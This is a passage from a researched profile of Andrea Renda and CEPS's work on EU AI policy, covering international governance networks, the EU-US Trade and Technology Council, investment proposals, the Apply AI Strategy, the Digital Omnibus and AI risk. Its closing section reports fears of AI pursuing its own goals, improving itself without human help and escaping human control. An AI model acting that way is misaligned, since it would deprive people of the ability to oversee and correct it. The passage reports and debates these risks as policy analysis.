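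The Commission formally withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in the second half of 2025, according to Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability* (2026), so victims must rely on national law and the updated Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products.

### A network or one authority

Renda does most of his international work through the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings and CEPS founded in 2019 and which he co-leads. It holds private discussions for outside experts and for officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

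After nine of these meetings, the forum's researchers published their first report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021). It made 15 recommendations on aligning regulation, developing technical standards and doing joint research. The researchers wanted governments to agree on definitions, compare approaches to risk and auditing, and work together on technologies that protect privacy. A British minister praised the report, but this does not show that any government changed its policy because of it.

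By 2025 there were many more international initiatives. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, which Renda again co-authored, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued against putting one body in charge. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had called for one like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

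They argued that because AI changes quickly and even its developers understand little about it, no single organisation would have all the expertise it needed, and a large one might react slowly. Small groups of similar countries, they argued, can agree on more than the whole UN can, particularly while the United States and China are rivals. They added that several overlapping bodies can try different approaches, and if one fails the others continue. They compared this arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body.

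Their main example was the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, it adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. Another 49 governments later joined a group supporting the code, and the OECD created a system for companies to report on how they apply it. This is good evidence that a small group can act fast and that others will follow.

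It is weaker evidence that a network can control a dangerous technology, because the code is voluntary. If one reckless developer could cause harm worldwide, the participation of dozens of other governments and companies would not help much. Extra forums provide a backup if one fails, but they do not stop a company or a country that refuses to take part. This is the strongest reason to want an authority with inspection powers.

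Kerry and colleagues answered that AI has far more uses than nuclear energy and that geopolitical tension makes a central body unrealistic. The first objection is stronger against a single regulator for all AI than against one that inspects only the most powerful models. The second is not decisive either, since the IAEA began in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

The paper discloses that Meta and Microsoft, both corporate members of CEPS, also donate to Brookings. Large developers may well prefer voluntary codes to an international inspector, although three of OpenAI's founders were asking for one.

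The forum continued after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, but its subject became more difficult. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) described a general shift towards winning a national "AI race". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the results for the forum's meeting in July 2026. An American-led group on supply chains had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up a Chinese-backed AI organisation. The UN had held its first AI dialogue for all 193 members. The G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts that June, although its reporting system had been updated a month earlier.

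So the world has many bodies, as Kerry and colleagues wanted, but several of them belong to rival camps. The EU has since moved some way towards supporting a central institution. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, it backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The power to monitor is much weaker than the power to inspect or prohibit, and the United States opposes international regulation of AI.

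### Work for the EU-US council and the OECD

Renda also directed the Trade and Technology Dialogue, a project that supported official talks between the EU and the United States. The two sides had created the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 to coordinate policy on matters such as AI, standards and supply chains. Ministers met periodically, and ten working groups did the detailed work. Chatham House's *What is the TTC?* (2022) lists three ministerial meetings by December 2022, the last of which focused on first results.

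CEPS led the consortium that ran the Dialogue for three years from spring 2022. The EU paid the whole budget of €1.89 million, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Dialogue*. The consortium acted more as a support service than as an independent research group. It arranged meetings between officials and outside groups, summarised what those groups wanted, and wrote papers when the Council needed them.

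The Council agreed in 2023 to develop a proposed code of conduct for generative models, and this work fed into the G7's code. There is no evidence of how much the Dialogue contributed. The last ministerial meeting took place in Leuven in April 2024, before the US election, and the new administration did not revive the format, so the Dialogue's contract ran longer than the talks it was meant to support. The European Commission now describes the Council as a forum that operated from 2021 to 2024.

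The OECD work has lasted better. CEPS lists Renda as co-chair of the Working Group on Risk in the OECD's network of AI experts. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and in 2024 it merged its expert work with that of the Global Partnership on AI, bringing together 44 governments. The OECD also develops systems for reporting AI incidents. These are collective projects, so a co-chair's influence on them is hard to isolate. The technical work continued under the second Trump administration, with an update of the Hiroshima reporting system in 2026, even as the G7 leaders paid it less attention.

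### The Brussels effect

The EU hoped that the AI Act would shape rules elsewhere, as its data protection law had done, through what is known as the Brussels effect. Renda thinks the Act will have limited influence abroad unless Europe also invests in AI. Kerry and colleagues gave the reasoning in the 2025 network paper, arguing that infrastructure and investment determine who leads in AI, and that this leadership shapes international governance. They cited estimates of total AI investment of $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. Europe had plenty of researchers and internet infrastructure but wasn't producing the companies that attract investors.

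The opposing view is that the size of the European market matters more than where companies build AI. Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", argued that foreign companies follow EU rules to keep their European customers, and often apply the same rules everywhere because running two versions costs more. EU privacy law, for example, affected Google even though Europe had no equivalent company. Bloomberg Government's *EU AI Regulation Ripples Through Tech Value Chains, US Business* (2024) explained that the AI Act similarly covers foreign companies that supply AI in the EU or whose systems produce results affecting people there. Kerry and colleagues themselves noted that Brazil's AI bill resembled the EU's, while India preferred a lighter approach.

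Bradford's argument probably works better for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. Training a separate model for Europe is expensive, so a developer has reason to document and test one model to EU standards. A recruitment tool is easier to sell in two versions, one with extra checks for Europe and a simpler one for other markets. Developers can also delay a release in Europe, which is a more serious threat when Europeans have few good alternatives of their own. Renda's concern about investment is well founded on that point.

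Enforcement will also matter, because foreign companies have less reason to change their practices worldwide if they expect it to be weak. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Europe can therefore question the leading American developers without having a company of the same size. But by Stan's count, the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its new powers began.

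## Investment, adoption, simpler rules and AI risk, 2024 to 2026

By the time the AI Act became law in 2024, Renda was arguing that Europe led the world in regulating AI but had fallen far behind in investing in it. *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) proposed a programme costing €100 billion to €120 billion over seven years. For comparison, Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for all fields of science, has about €95 billion for the seven years to 2027.

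According to figures Renda cites, private investors put €62.5 billion into AI in the United States in 2023 and at most €9 billion into AI in the EU and the UK combined. The EU alone received less than a tenth of the American total. Renda and Pierre-Alexandre Balland, CEPS's Chief Data Scientist, had also found that over 60% of venture capital for AI went to American start-ups, 17% to Chinese ones and only 6% to European ones. The European money was concentrated in London, Munich, Paris and Eindhoven, whose companies hardly worked together. In a CEPS (2023) explainer, written for a Commission expert group they both belonged to, they called for more investment in these hubs and better links between them. Balland also directs AI World, a data project on artificial intelligence (Rossi, 2026, in *CEPS Ideas Lab*).

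Public money may not close this gap, since the American figure is all private investment. Renda replies that the US government has also long supported its technology industry, for instance by buying chips for the Apollo programme and, more recently, by subsidising chip factories.

### One programme from three proposals

Renda wanted to combine three existing ideas. The Commission's independent Scientific Advice Mechanism had proposed a "CERN for AI in science" in March 2024, after a request from Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund jointly. The research network CLAIRE had campaigned since 2018 for an "AI moonshot", a central hub linked to research centres across Europe. Several writers had also called for a fund for open digital infrastructure, modelled partly on Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund.

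| Proposal | What it would provide | Timetable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI in science | Computing power, AI models and training for scientists | None given | None given |
| AI moonshot | European alternatives to the dominant generative AI products | 2024–2029 | €100 billion |
| Sovereign technology fund | Open AI models, data spaces, digital identity and payments | 6–24 months | €10 billion |
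| Renda's combined programme | Trustworthy AI for science, industry and public services | Main results by the end of 2034 | €100–120 billion |

Renda does not break down his total, but it is close to the sum of the two prices in the table. euRobotics' *Moonshot proposal* argued that normal EU funding could not deliver an effort on this scale. Its main concerns were health care, education and law enforcement, where it said European values differed markedly from those of the countries supplying the technology.

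Renda also considered a proposal in CEPS's *Launching an ‘AI moonshot’ to develop a European large language model* (2024) for an open European model in three sizes. The smallest would fit on a phone, and the largest would be comparable with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

### Renda's conditions for success

Renda thought the programme needed a measurable goal, a case for spending the money this way, a form of management and a timetable. He acknowledged that none of these was yet clear and offered a first outline.

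The goal was to get advanced, trustworthy AI designed, built and adopted in Europe by 2035. This is much broader than the purpose of CERN, which builds machines for basic research that no company would pay for. Renda's programme would cover everything from laboratory research to use in hospitals or factories, often in competition with commercial products. Airbus, which he also mentions as a precedent, is a closer comparison for that part of the plan.

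Renda wanted one or more entrepreneurial leaders to run the programme with wide discretion. Researchers, companies and other interested groups would take part in governance but not in daily management. The leaders would back several lines of research at once, because nobody could know in advance which would work, and centres around Europe would test the results. Some work would have to wait, since public services, for example, might need secure digital infrastructure before they could use the new systems. Renda left the legal form open, with an EU public-private partnership or a new body among the options. National governments and private foundations could share the cost.

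The case for spending the money is the weakest part of the proposal. Renda asks what would happen without the programme, whether another policy would work better, and whether trustworthy AI would cost more or reach the market later. These are the right questions, but he doesn't answer them. That is a serious omission in a proposal of this size and a surprising one from a specialist in the costs and benefits of regulation, though it is more forgivable in a paper meant to start a discussion.

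One of Renda's technical arguments also dated quickly. He suggested that American researchers had lost interest in machine reasoning, which gave Europe an opening to build more reliable systems. Two months later, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, and its American competitors soon followed. Renda was partly thinking of methods that combine neural networks with explicit logic, which differ from o1's approach, but Europe could no longer count on its rivals neglecting the problem. His criticism that generative models make things up has held up better.

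### What the Commission did from January 2025

In January 2025 the Commission announced a "CERN for AI" in its Competitiveness Compass, a plan for the European economy. Although the timing fits, this is not evidence that Renda's paper changed the Commission's mind, because the idea was already popular. The Commission's own scientific advisers had proposed a version four months before he did, and Reddel and Pataki (2024) made a similar case in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* in October 2024. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* called for a more ambitious project and argued that catching up would become more expensive the longer the EU waited.

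The Commission then launched several schemes instead of one large institution. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI to mobilise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. AI Factories give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers, and the planned Gigafactories would be much larger. The think tank HCSS described the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 as a decisive shift from regulation towards growth. RAISE, launched later that year, provides resources for AI in science. It resembles the scientific advisers' proposal more than Renda's because it doesn't extend to industry and public services.

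Renda soon had doubts about the computing projects. In a November 2025 report, he and his CEPS colleague Nicoleta Kyosovska asked whether the factories and Gigafactories would be "sanctuaries of innovation, or cathedrals in the desert" (AISB, *Food for thought*, 2025). "Cathedral in the desert" is an Italian expression for a grand public investment with no useful connection to the local economy.

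The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, unions and civil society in the EU, raised related objections to the Commission's plan to expand cloud and AI capacity. EESC (2026) warned that the plan relied on funding nobody had secured and did not establish whether Europe could generate enough electricity for the new data centres. It also thought the expansion could make Europe more dependent on foreign companies unless public money and purchasing supported European ones.

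### The Apply AI Strategy

The Commission published its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025 to increase AI use in eleven sectors. Renda welcomed its attention to each sector's needs and its support for a common open-source European model. His criticisms mainly concern how the Commission will carry out the strategy, and CEPS (2026) summarised them when it launched a task force on the strategy.

He objected first that the strategy had no dedicated budget. The Commission had pointed to about €1 billion from existing programmes, but that was little for eleven sectors. The European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed for the EU budget from 2028, could provide more, but the strategy did not settle how it would connect to the fund. In the task force's prospectus, CEPS warned of a repeat of 2021, when the EU drew up industrial plans separately from its policies on AI, skills and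 climate.

The second problem is computing. Large data centres suit companies that train big models or search through millions of possible drugs. But a car has to process its sensor data on the spot, and many European hospitals keep their software on local servers. Such users may need small models and local equipment more than time on a supercomputer. The factories can still help these users, since a company can train a model centrally and run a smaller version locally. But the amount of computing power Europe builds is a poor measure of how many companies it helps.

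CEPS also asked whether the strategy should put "humans first" instead of "AI first", the Commission's approach of encouraging organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. A "humans first" policy would favour systems designed to help workers do more over systems designed to replace them. It is hard to see how the EU would apply this, because the same document-processing software can free a civil servant for other work or eliminate the job, depending on the employer. The most practical way would probably be to attach conditions to public funding and purchasing.

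The task force covers three of the eleven sectors:

| Track | Uses it will study | Obstacles named in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Health and pharmaceuticals | Diagnosis, drug discovery, personalised medicine | Incompatible patient data; only half of EU countries fund AI in health care |
| Cars and transport | Automated driving, predictive maintenance, supply chains | Low use of AI in 2024: 11% in manufacturing and 8% in transport |
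| Government | Case processing, chatbots, fraud detection | Procurement, worth €2 trillion a year, which is also the biggest opportunity |

In each track, the researchers ask the same five questions:

- Which uses of AI would bring the most benefit, and how mature are they?
- What computing power and software do they need, and what is missing?
- How can organisations obtain and share the necessary data?
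- Which flagship projects should come first?
- How much control over the technology does Europe need, and what steps would achieve it?

On the health track, the prospectus reports that health professionals see note-taking and the allocation of staff and equipment as immediate uses for AI, but that the strategy focuses more on diagnosis and drug discovery. Simple administrative tools might bring results sooner, with fewer regulatory obstacles.

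The meetings run from June to December 2026. A final report and briefs for each sector are due to be published in February 2027, before the Competitiveness Fund is meant to start.

### The digital rulebook

Companies that adopt AI in Europe also have to follow rules on privacy, online platforms, data sharing and cybersecurity. In 2025 CEPS set up another task force, chaired by Renda and the economist J. Scott Marcus, to study how these laws fit together. According to CADE's *EU digital laws simplified by CEPS Task Force to boost innovation*, the task force favours targeted relief, especially for small and medium-sized companies, and stronger safeguards. It also wants better impact assessments, independent reviews of laws already in force, and software that helps companies comply.

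These mostly change how the EU makes and applies rules rather than abolish duties. The task force announced them before its first workshop, so they are the organisers' starting position, not conclusions from the debate. CEPS's programme includes supervised trials of new products, exemptions for small firms, and how the AI Act fits with other laws. CEPS promised to record disagreements among participants as well as any consensus.

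CADE listed March 2026 as the date for the final report, but CEPS later planned to circulate only a draft in May. The Commission's changes to the AI Act became law in July, which left the task force very little time to influence them.

A second CEPS project looked beyond individual laws to the digital single market, the EU's aim of one market for digital goods, services and data under common rules. The CEPS paper *Building One Europe One Market* (2026), by Artur Bogucki and Raquel Jorge Ricart, is part of a programme run by Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund. The paper followed an April 2026 agreement in which Parliament, Council and Commission committed to a timetable for single market laws, with quarterly progress checks.

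Bogucki and Jorge Ricart welcomed the agreement as a starting point, but argued that the market's main problem was structural rather than a lack of legislative ambition. The project began with a review of studies that the Commission, businesses and think tanks published between 2023 and 2026. The researchers grouped the obstacles into four structural problems, mapped how these affected one another, and derived four priorities from them. This is a sensible way to organise a crowded debate, but it favours obstacles that Brussels organisations already write about, which may not be the most expensive ones for a small company elsewhere.

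The number of authorities may be a structural problem. A dataset compiled by Zenner and hosted by CEPS lists 171 EU digital laws, which 315 bodies enforce under 597 overlapping mandates. Zenner and Koomen (2026) used these figures in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* to argue that the EU had written rules faster than it had built the capacity to enforce them. TikTok's recommendation system, for example, comes under four major laws with different regulators and conflicting deadlines. In 2024 the German data protection authorities issued 416 fines, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each.

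Zenner heads the office of Axel Voss, who had earlier attacked the cost estimates for the AI Act. Here Zenner and Koomen want both stronger enforcement and less complexity. These aims are compatible because a company could deal with fewer authorities and still be more likely to face a penalty.

That September CEPS also published a commentary on the subject, which PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *The EU’s digital rulebook has reached a turning point*. The commentary describes the EU's digital rules as the most extensive in the world.

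### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. It also banned apps that create fake nude images of people.

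The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. More time will help companies prepare, but it won't make conformity assessments cheaper. Meanwhile, job applicants ranked by software must wait another sixteen months for the Act's protections.

The Commission's wider package also covers privacy, data and cybersecurity. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the simplification drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. According to Duball (2026) in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, insisted in November that simplification did not mean deregulation or weaker protections.

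The economics think tank Bruegel offers a way to test that claim by separating changes that make society as a whole better off from those that shift benefits from one group to another. It found that the Commission had not analysed these effects rigorously and was too focused on catching up with the United States.

Two industry demands from DIGITALEUROPE (2026) show the difference. The first was for companies to report security incidents under all the relevant laws, including the AI Act, through one portal and on one form. This would save work without obviously harming anyone. The second was to move the rules on data stored on people's devices, which now rely mainly on consent, fully into the EU's general data protection law. That could reduce pop-up requests, but it could also let companies use some data without asking. The CEPS task force's combination of relief and safeguards fits the first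 demand easily, but the second would need a closer look at who gains and who loses.

### AI risk

In September 2026 CEPS published *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks*, which addresses the dangers of the most capable systems. The paper opens by describing the debate over these dangers as increasingly divisive. It lists risks that some people regard as catastrophic: AI that helps to create weapons or carry out cyberattacks, pursues its own goals, or improves itself without human help. It adds that AI agents, which can act with little supervision, have increased fears of losing control. Earlier in the year, a commentary listed on CEPS's AI page had discussed Claude Mythos, a model whose cybersecurity risks its developer, Anthropic, called "unprecedented".

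Renda gave his own view two days after the September commentary appeared, in Euronews' *AI isn't a threat if kept 'under control and public', expert says* (2026). A former Anthropic researcher had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Renda replied that people had already built things capable of killing everyone, and that "stupid technology" could do it too. He thought the main problem was that outsiders knew too little about what happened inside companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He called for much more auditing of these companies and more public research.

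The comparison with other technologies is a weak answer, because the existence of nuclear weapons doesn't make the researcher's estimate less likely to be right. Renda's call for audits is stronger. He also said it would be very stupid to program AI with powers that people cannot control, which suggests that developers can choose not to. But they train models instead of programming each ability, and may discover only afterwards what a model can do. Audits could reveal such abilities earlier, though they would reduce the danger only if someone had the power to act on the results.

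A group of European experts took a more urgent view the same month in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). Monika Schnitzer, an economist at LMU Munich, convened the group, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center led the editing. The group called for "urgent and far-reaching action beginning this year" and named cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control over AI as threats. It warned that even if the world avoided these, most of the wealth and power from AI would by default end up outside Europe. The project took no funding from companies, governments or EU institutions. Industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote, and contributors did not have to endorse the whole text.

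Renda had also warned in 2024 about dependence on a few foreign companies. The larger disagreement is over priorities and pace. The group left AI adoption outside its scope, while CEPS made it the subject of its 2026 task force. Renda's large-scale programme would have delivered its main results by the end of 2034, whereas the group believes Europe's chance to act is shrinking every month. If the group is right, a programme on Renda's timetable could still help European hospitals and factories use AI, but it would come too late to give Europe much say in how the most powerful systems develop.
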